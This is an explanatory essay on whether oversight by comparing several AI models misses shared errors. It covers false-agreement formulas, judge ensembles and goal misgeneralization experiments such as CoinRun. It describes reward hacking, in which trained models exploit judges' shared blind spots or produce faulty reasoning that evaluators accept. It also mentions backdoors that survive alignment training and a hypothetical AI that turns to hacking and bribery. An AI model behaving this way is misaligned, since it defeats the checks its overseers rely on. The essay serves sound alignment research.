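# Whether disagreement-based oversight misses the errors most consequential for alignment

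## How disagreement between models is used to find errors

In disagreement-based oversight, several AI models answer the same question and a person reviews the cases where their answers differ. It needs no answer key, so it can be used where correct answers are missing or expensive. It also suits systems that produce more output than people can read. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes a comparison of this kind in office software. In the Council mode of Microsoft's research assistant, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model work on the same request, and a third model reports where they agree and where they diverge.

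The method interests researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Many such goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behavior that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. The paper's alternative is human feedback, in which people choose the better of two samples of a system's behavior. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and then scores the system during training in the person's place. This approach relies on people being able to tell which behavior is better. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks people cannot reliably evaluate unaided, including checking one model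 against another.

### Ensembles and how their members differ

An ensemble is a group of models that receive the same input so that their answers can be compared or combined. Comparing them is useful only if the models differ somewhere. The easiest way to make neural networks differ is to train each one with a different random seed, which determines its starting values and the order in which it receives the training examples. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every member on the whole dataset and found that varying the starting values and the data order was enough for good performance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate such deep ensembles as the gold standard for measuring a network's uncertainty.

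Builders can also vary the training settings, the architecture (the layout of the network), the training objective or the data. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested how much each change makes models' errors differ. They collected 82 image classifiers and paired a standard one, ResNet-50, with increasingly different models, ranging from one with only different starting values to one trained on a different dataset. For each pair, they measured the share of test images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. That share rose as the differences in training grew. The main comparison included only models of similar accuracy (74 to 78 percent), so differences in skill do not explain the rise. Combining ResNet-50, which was 76.5 percent accurate, with a model that had a different objective and different data, and was 75.5 percent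 accurate, raised accuracy to 83.4 percent.

Language models from different developers can differ in all these respects at once, but they can also have much in common, since developers use overlapping text and similar training procedures.

### From disagreement to review

A disagreement signal measures how much an ensemble's answers differ on each input. The simplest signal is whether the answers match. For numerical predictions, it is usually the variance across members. Christiano and colleagues used variance to choose which pairs of short video clips human raters would compare. They trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons already collected, had each model predict which clip in a pair a person would prefer, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

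In another version, the second model reads the first model's answer without producing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) averaged, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities that the second model assigned to each successive piece of the answer. Answers that were less probable under the second model got higher scores. They wanted to catch confident errors, which a model's uncertainty about its own answer cannot reveal. On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty and 50 percent for chance.

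Inputs for which the signal exceeds a cutoff go to a person, and the rest pass through. Gillis and Trappenberg write that this matters for safety because a person can step in when a model reports high uncertainty, but may not question a wrong answer given with 95 percent confidence.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes a router of this kind, built to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different developers read each page. The system accepted any field, such as a name or an address, for which both produced the same text, and a person checked the page to decide the rest. A second pair of models with its own human reviewer did the same work in parallel, and a final reviewer settled any differences between the two results. The two models in each pair agreed on more than 85 percent of the 13,595 fields in the finished benchmark. This figure slightly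 overstates the method's performance, because Yi had already dropped the columns with poor agreement. Before that, the models in each pair agreed on 75 to 80 percent of fields.

Yi trusts agreement between models on the assumption that they err independently. One pair had error rates of 8.7 and 4.4 percent on a test page, so under that assumption both models would be wrong on fewer than 0.4 percent of fields. The final word error rate on that page was only 0.3 percent, but two mistakes got through. One was in the surname Taibout, which the printer had hyphenated across two lines. Both models in the first pair mistook the hyphen for a faded letter and read "Taitbout", so the system accepted the name without human review. In the second pair, one model made the same mistake and the other made a different one, so the field went to a person, who chose "Taitbout". Because the two pairs' results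 now matched, the final reviewer never saw the field. Yi also had people check 60 randomly chosen accepted fields, and they found no errors, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of a few percent.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose two models must name the year the United States entered the Second World War. The right answer is 1941, and 1942 is a plausible wrong one.

| Outcome | First model | Second model | Signal | What happens |
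|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1941 | 1941 | Agreement | Accepted |
| Only the first wrong | 1942 | 1941 | Disagreement | Human review |
| Only the second wrong | 1941 | 1942 | Disagreement | Human review |
| Both wrong in the same way | 1942 | 1942 | Agreement | Accepted |

Without the correct answer, comparing two models' answers cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct answer. If the models give different wrong answers, such as 1942 and 1940, the router does flag the disagreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore count different wrong answers as disagreement when they measure how similar two models are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also warn against reading much into a high rate of agreement. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will agree on at least 81 percent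 of questions because both are usually right.

Gorbett and Jana measured their signal separately for the four outcomes. With one pair of models on MMLU, it was nine times as high when only the answering model was wrong as it was on average in the other three cases. With another pair, on trivia questions, it was eighteen times as high. The signal did not rise like this when both models were wrong. It can also fail for a whole pair. With two models of nearly equal accuracy on the trivia questions, wrong answers had a higher signal than right ones only 42 percent of the time, which Gorbett and Jana attribute to the models failing on the same questions.

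Adding members to an ensemble does not solve this problem. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, highly correlated members give a narrow spread of predictions even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

### False agreement and coverage

How often two models share an error depends on how often each one errs and on how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this in a formula. Take a set of claims that are all false and have two models judge each one. False agreement is the event that both accept the same false claim, and its rate is

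FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of false claims that the first model accepts, and p₂ is the share that the second accepts. The error correlation ρ (rho) measures how much more often the models err together than would be expected from their separate error rates. It is zero when the errors are independent and negative when the models tend to err on different claims.

The formula above follows from the definition of correlation. Independent errors would coincide at the rate p₁·p₂. The covariance of two errors is the rate at which they coincide minus p₁·p₂, and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Substituting this and solving for the rate at which the errors coincide gives the formula.

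Two models cannot share more errors than the better one makes, so FA never exceeds the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Gorbett and colleagues use this limit to define coverage, the share of the more accurate model's errors that the second model exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

In their example, one model has an error rate of 10 percent and another has 5 percent, so out of 1,000 false claims the weaker model accepts 100 and the better one accepts 50. The table shows the results for independent errors, full overlap and a correlation in between.

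| Error correlation ρ | Claims both accept | False agreement | Claims flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 0.5% | 140 | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | 2.5% | about 101 | 51% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 50 | 5% | 50 | 0% |

False agreement varies tenfold across the rows, even though the individual error rates are the same in each. Full overlap corresponds here to a correlation of about 0.69, because two models with different error rates cannot err on exactly the same claims. A moderate-sounding correlation can therefore be close to the worst case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges (models that evaluate other models' output) that differed only in their random seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models.

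The bottom row also shows that a router can seem to work when it no longer catches any of the better model's errors. It still flags 50 claims, and reviewers find a real error behind every flag, but all of those errors are the weaker model's.

Choosing a more unusual second model may not reduce false agreement, because that model may also be less accurate. Suppose an operator replaces the second model, which errs 10 percent of the time, with one that errs 30 percent of the time, and the correlation between the models' errors drops from 0.3 to 0.1. False agreement stays at 2.5 percent, because the lower correlation is offset by an increase in p₁·p₂, the rate at which both models would err if their errors were independent.

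### Where the dispute lies

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined a router for computer-security alerts. Two models with quite different designs sorted 82,332 network traffic records into four severity levels, with error rates of 19.3 and 19.7 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8 percent of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4 percent. On some of those records the models gave different wrong answers, which a router can catch. They gave the same wrong answer on 9,722 records, or 11.8 percent, so disagreement exposed roughly 39 percent of the better model's errors.

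The dangerous mistake in this setting is rating an attack as less severe than it is. McDonnell and colleagues report that the models agreed in 90.6 percent of such mistakes. But they counted only the mistakes that remained after applying a rule that takes the more severe rating whenever the models differ, and this rule had already removed most of the dangerous mistakes made under disagreement. When the two models' outputs were simply averaged instead, the share under agreement was about 41 percent. The 90.6 percent figure is therefore not evidence that models share dangerous errors more often than other errors.

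Yi expects routers to become more precise as models improve and agree more often. McDonnell and colleagues saw a small effect in the opposite direction. Strengthening one of their two models raised its accuracy by half a percentage point and made the models disagree less often, but the share of attacks and other traffic rated too low rose from 1.83 to 2.18 percent.

Both sides accept that comparing models necessarily misses the errors they share, but they disagree about which errors those are. Coverage, the share of a model's errors that disagreement reveals, counts minor and serious errors alike, so a pair of models with 90 percent coverage could still miss all of the most serious ones. Some researchers argue that this is true of alignment because its worst errors have causes that affect every model in an ensemble, such as a training objective that rewards an unintended goal as much as the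 intended one. Others reply that builders can make models differ on exactly those points, or can divide the work into parts that people can check themselves.

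## The argument that the dangerous errors are the shared ones

The argument that comparing models misses the worst errors rests on four premises:

1. Agreement among the members of an ensemble carries no information about the errors they share.
2. Models make the same errors when those errors have a common cause.
3. The gravest alignment failures have common causes.
4. Optimizing outputs to score well with an ensemble leads to outputs that all its members overrate.

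If all four hold, people who review only disagreements spend their time on the less important errors, and developers who train a model to satisfy an ensemble make the important ones more common.

### What agreement reveals

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a version of the first premise for judges that give numerical scores. They treat each score as the true quality of an answer plus the judge's error:

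r = q + e

If the true quality rises by any amount h and every judge's error falls by the same amount, each score becomes (q + h) + (e − h), which is still q + e. The average and spread of the scores don't change either, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two situations.

Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three judges may be overrating it by 5 points. The lower half of the table shows that the same problem arises when the judges disagree.

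| True quality | Errors of the three judges | Scores | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| 3 | +5, +5, +5 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| 8 | −1, 0, +1 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 |
| 3 | +4, +5, +6 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 |

Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between judges. The formal result requires the shifts to average zero across the possible answers to a question. This is only a convention, because a separate term in the model absorbs any shift that applies equally to all the answers. The scores cannot reveal that shift either.

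The result assumes that nothing is known beyond the scores. In practice, people often have a source of truth outside the ensemble, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a trusted label. If three judges have almost always been right when they agreed on similar labeled cases, their agreement on a new case is good evidence. But that evidence comes from the labels, and it weakens as the new case becomes less like the labeled ones.

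A stronger model does not necessarily provide an independent standard for judging other models. Afrin and Shihab show that when researchers measure several judges against one stronger model, that model's own random errors are indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges. They also found that the answer rankings of two such reference models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an independent standard is most needed.

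Checking models' answers for contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong but consistent, so the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in their text answers. The check finds much less in models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

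### When a common cause produces a common error

Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded the answers that a judge model accepted. To teach the models to abstain when unsure, they made the judges strict enough that each accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. Four judges from four labs then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. On one set of questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

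A majority vote of five judges did not help, and rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. After training, the two models refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals they had known.

Errors without a pattern did not spread this way. Yue and Vance also built a grader that rewarded wrong answers by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the question's subject. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new questions, which is the chance rate. A judge can therefore teach a model its mistake about a whole kind of question, and developers who use the same judge may give their models the same mistake.

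But a common cause does not always produce a common error. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human judgments, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. This is called underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new inputs.

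Conversely, removing an obvious common cause may change little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, although the correlation again fell. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The second premise therefore tends to hold, but the size of the effect depends on the cause and the models.

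### Whether the gravest failures have common causes

An error is consequential here to the extent that its harm is severe and irreversible and people are unlikely to notice the error in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why errors in alignment research may have all three features. It considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. Later experiments in physics exposed mistakes such as the belief that light travels through an invisible aether, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

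Bowkis and colleagues also expect such mistakes to have common causes. AI agents may share weights, training data and a reward model. Human reviewers share biases, and research projects rely on the same assumptions and methods. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, their conclusions can all be wrong. Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will then be far too confident.

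Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much shared failures can matter with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always coincide. Dung and Mai then assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability and models that only pretend to be aligned. They judged that five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques that are easiest to add to current training: human feedback, AI feedback, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. Other techniques had different weaknesses. Representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, was not threatened by several of these conditions.

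Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They compare safety techniques, not the members of an ensemble. Proponents of the third premise point to goals misgeneralized from a common training objective, blind spots shared by the people who gave the feedback, and mistakes on tasks humans cannot check. Each could plausibly affect many models at once. But the premise requires that severe errors be shared more often than mild ones, and neither paper tests this.

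The argument has clear exceptions in both directions. Many shared errors do little harm. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the models they had trained with the four strict judges gave the right capital in 90 to 95 percent of the cases they had refused, so the training had not erased the answers. The misread surname in Yi's directories was also a shared error that posed little danger.

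However, an error found in only one model can be catastrophic. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and standard alignment training failed to remove it. They also cite work in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code made models behave badly in many unrelated situations. A second model without the trigger or that fine-tuning would probably respond differently, so comparing the two could expose the problem. To prevent irreversible harm, the comparison would have to happen before the first model acted.

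The argument also risks being circular. Comparing members' answers cannot, by definition, reveal an error they all share. If an error counts as more consequential partly because it goes unnoticed, shared errors will look more consequential whatever their effects. A fair test would compare the severity and reversibility of shared and unshared errors before review removes any of them.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that if reviewers resolve every disagreement correctly, any catastrophic error that remains must be a shared one. This is a good reason to look for shared errors, but it leaves open how many of them are catastrophic.

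### What optimization does to shared errors

The fourth premise concerns ensembles used for more than flagging cases for review. Developers often also use the judges to choose between outputs or to train a model. The model can then score well by exploiting the judges' errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

In the simplest case, best-of-K selection, a model generates K candidate answers, the judges score each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest average score. A candidate can win because it is good or because the judges overrate it. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is badly overrated.

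Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on this effect. Let z be the average of the judges' errors on a candidate, and suppose that large values of z are no more likely than under a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. The winner cannot be overrated by more than the largest z among the candidates. For any positive number t, the expected value of that largest error is at most

(log K)/t + t·v/2

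The first term grows with the number of candidates, and the second with the variance of the error. Setting t to √(2 log K / v) makes the sum as small as possible and gives the bound

expected overrating ≤ √(2v · log K)

Here log is the natural logarithm. For J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

v = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

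As J grows, the first part of v disappears and the second approaches ρσ². Adding judges therefore removes their independent errors but leaves the shared ones. The table assumes normally distributed errors and gives the bound in multiples of σ, the typical size of one judge's error.

| Judges | Bound with 32 candidates | Bound with 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Four judges, independent errors | 1.32 | 1.86 |
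| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the bound for an unlimited number of judges choosing among 1,024 candidates is the same as for a single judge choosing among 32. The bound grows slowly. For the same judges, going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises it by only 41 percent. It is also only an upper limit on how overrated the winner is on average. When errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest error among many candidates approaches the bound, but the most overrated candidate may not win. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the winner's average overrating never exceeded 56 percent of the bound.

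They also tested five real judge models on 120 grade-school math problems, each with 32 candidate answers. The average of all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overrated its choices less. Still, it picked a correct answer for only 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had a correct candidate. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not do detectably better than the plain average.

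#### Reward-model ensembles

The 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues show that ensembles of reward models correct some errors and leave others. In one test, a language model wrote up to 64 summaries of each Reddit post, and reward models chose the best. A larger reward model then compared that choice with a summary from the starting model. Choices by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of the time. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90 percent for five with different pretraining seeds. The larger reward model had learned from the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors, but a separately trained language model also preferred the ensembles' choices.

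Several errors survived when Eisenstein and colleagues trained models against the more diverse ensemble:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half its answers in list form, compared with roughly 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data.
- A model trained to write good summaries made them twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post.
- A model trained to summarize news articles accurately wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

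Their explanation is that training moves the outputs far from the examples people had compared, into areas where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. However, the members did not always match closely. Of the five assistants trained against one member each, only three came to use lists about as often as the assistant trained against the ensemble. An average can follow the majority and hide a difference that a reviewer might have noticed.

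*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that larger ensembles cannot remove a bias their members share. The paper analyzes training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Weakening the penalty therefore magnifies the same error. If the reward models overrate an answer by 2 points, its probability before rescaling is about 7 times too high when λ is 1, and about 55 times too high when λ is 0.5.

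The theorem assumes that the ensemble's members are independent draws from some distribution of reward models. As the number of members n grows, the result of training on their average reward approaches the result of training on the distribution's mean, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the mean equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble eliminates reward hacking. If the mean is biased, the trained model converges on what the biased reward favors.

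#### Faulty answers that several judges accept

Optimization can also find faulty reasoning that several language models rate as correct. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on grade-school math without showing it the answers. They asked four evaluators, including the model itself, whether each solution was correct, and used their average confidence in a "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators rated as correct. In an earlier run with the model as its only evaluator, the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

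Such errors can carry over to judges not used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a model trained against one judge could learn to produce outputs that stronger judges also overrated. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on math problems while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but accuracy stayed at 20 percent. A strict ensemble of judges from three model families accepted 55 percent of the resulting errors, and training directly against the ensemble did not solve the problem. But the ensemble rejected the other 45 percent, so training against one judge had not made every error a shared one.

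Optimization favors only errors that make an answer look better than it is. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows why this can help people find them. If a judge overrates outputs that the original model rarely produces, ordinary samples miss the error, but a model optimized against the judge produces those outputs often. If the judge underrates typical outputs, optimization steers the model away from them, so its samples no longer reveal the error.

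Recognizing an overrated output still requires some outside source of truth, though even a small amount may help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 1 percent of the evaluation prompts, accuracy declined only slightly during extended training instead of collapsing.

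## Goals that fit the training objective and fail elsewhere

A model can earn full reward throughout training while pursuing a goal its designers never intended, if that goal and the intended one call for the same actions in every training situation. The difference appears only in new situations where the two goals call for different actions. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It is a leading candidate for a serious error that different models make because of a shared cause.

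### How the same data can fit two goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 for yes, 0 for no). Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she prefers to pay less, hates stops and dislikes night flights. The weights +1, −5 and +2 describe someone who likes expensive night flights. Yet both sets of weights correctly predict which flight Alice picked from each of two past lists. The table adds a third list that the assistant has not seen.

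| List | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past list 1 | Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 (best) | 9 (best) |
| | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Past list 2 | Cost 8, non-stop, night | −11 (best) | 10 (best) |
| | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| New list | Cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 (best) | 4 |
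| | Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 (best) |

Each past list had only one non-stop flight, and both sets of weights ranked it first, so Alice's choices did not show how she feels about price and time of day. In the new list both flights are non-stop, so the ranking depends on price and time of day, and the wrong weights favor the flight she would like less.

The flight data are underspecified, like the preference data behind the 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found this problem in several fields. Retraining a model with a different random seed could change its performance on a different kind of data without changing its test score. Training can also underspecify an agent's goals, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*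 (2023) calls all the goals that fit the agent's training behavior its "training-compatible goal set". Which of these goals the agent learns depends partly on chance and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network design and training method to favor some rules over others.

### Lost competence and misdirected competence

A model in an unfamiliar situation may also stop working. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit colored spheres in a particular order in a simulated 3D world. During training, a partner bot that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it steered skillfully around obstacles and followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though its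 input included the penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define it as a case where the model can do the intended task in the new situation, with at most a little extra tuning, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Their definition does not require the model to represent that goal explicitly.

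Competence makes this failure dangerous. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI programmer that has learned to make people click "merge" on its code, although its designers wanted it to write good code. At first, writing good code is the best way to get clicks, but a much more capable system might find that hacking and bribery work better. This scenario is hypothetical, but possibilities like it are why alignment researchers take toy versions of the problem seriously.

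### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known toy example. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a route. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that learned to go right would earn exactly the same reward as one that learned to get the coin.

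Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way, so they also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents got the visible coin somewhat more often, which suggests that they had not learned to ignore it completely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score.

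When the coin's position was random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and more randomization reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Agents trained this way also found coins elsewhere.

Varying the training environment does not always work so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Designers also have to know which feature to vary. In CoinRun, the coin's position is an obvious choice, but a system in wide use depends on many conditions that happened to stay constant during training.

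CoinRun also provides a small test of whether two networks trained on the same reward learn the same wrong goal. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Both used the same image-processing layers. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Comparing the two would have revealed a conflict at the passable wall but not at a misplaced coin, which neither had learned to value.

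Goal misgeneralization can also occur outside games and without a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each sample, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user replied. Every sample was consistent with both the goal of asking for the values it needed and the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

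### Keeping every rule that fits

To address underspecification, Shah and colleagues suggest that a system represent all the functions that do well on the training data, rather than settle on one, and defer to a person wherever those functions disagree. The system could approximate this with an ensemble, or with a Bayesian neural network, which assigns probabilities to different possible network weights.

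Alice's assistant would keep every set of weights that explains her past choices. On the new list, some sets rank the cheap day flight first and others the expensive night flight, so the assistant asks her which she prefers. Her answer also lets it rule out some of the sets. For example, if she picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, the assistant can discard every set that gives cost a positive weight. A CoinRun agent that kept both goals would likewise stop and ask for advice the first time it saw a coin away from the end of a level.

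Shah and colleagues point out several difficulties besides the computation required. A system that acts only when all the functions agree may ask too many questions. Alice's assistant, for example, would have to ask whether she prefers to pay less for the same flight. A system that averages the functions by probability depends heavily on the probabilities it started with. If "go right" began as far more likely than "get the coin", and both fit the data equally well, "go right" would remain far more likely.

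The proposal calls for all the functions that fit, but a practical ensemble contains only the few that training happened to find. Deferral can work only if these include the intended goal, or at least something that conflicts with the unintended one at the right moment.

### Why retraining may repeat the mistake

Skeptics doubt that comparing agents trained with different random seeds will reveal an unintended goal, because new seeds leave the objective and the inductive biases unchanged. If "go right" is easier to learn than "get the coin", ten retrained agents may all run past the coin without disagreeing. Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to be easier to learn in many cases, because these goals rely on simpler features or bring reward more often. They report that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

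Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, support the objection with a simple mathematical model. Imagine a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of behaving. It uses policy i with probability wᵢ, which is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, the mixture earns J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Training that follows the gradient of J changes each ηᵢ at the rate

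dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Now take two policies that both earn the highest possible reward, r*. The gap between them changes at the rate

d(η₁ − η₂)/dt = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − J)

While any worse policy remains in the mixture, J is below r*, so if the first policy starts out more probable, the gap and the ratio w₁/w₂ both grow. Training thus favors the policy that was already more probable, even though both earn the same reward. Models fine-tuned from the same base model start out favoring the same policy, so in this idealized setting they all shift further toward it. Real training also changes the policies themselves, which the mathematical model leaves out.

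Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model with two policies. One answered multiple-choice questions labeled "A" and refused those labeled "B", and the other did the reverse. Averaged over five seeds, reinforcement learning on the "A" questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent and lowered accuracy on the same questions labeled "B" from 40 percent to zero. Training favored the same policy throughout, but that policy earned more reward, so the experiment does not test how training selects between two equally rewarded goals.

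### What happens when researchers retrain agents

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went for the gem, following color instead of shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) provide the most direct evidence on seeds in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the experiment in a simplified maze with 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, as the skeptics would expect, though several competent agents had no preference.

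They then tested the same agents with a green line instead of the red one. Many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. An image file stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, and the agents had apparently learned to detect the goal mainly through one of these color channels. Which channel they used was arbitrary. If the designer had wanted agents that look for lines, comparing a few of these agents would usually have missed the failure in the red-line test and often have caught it in the green-line test. Agents trained identically can therefore agree almost unanimously in one new situation and split in another.

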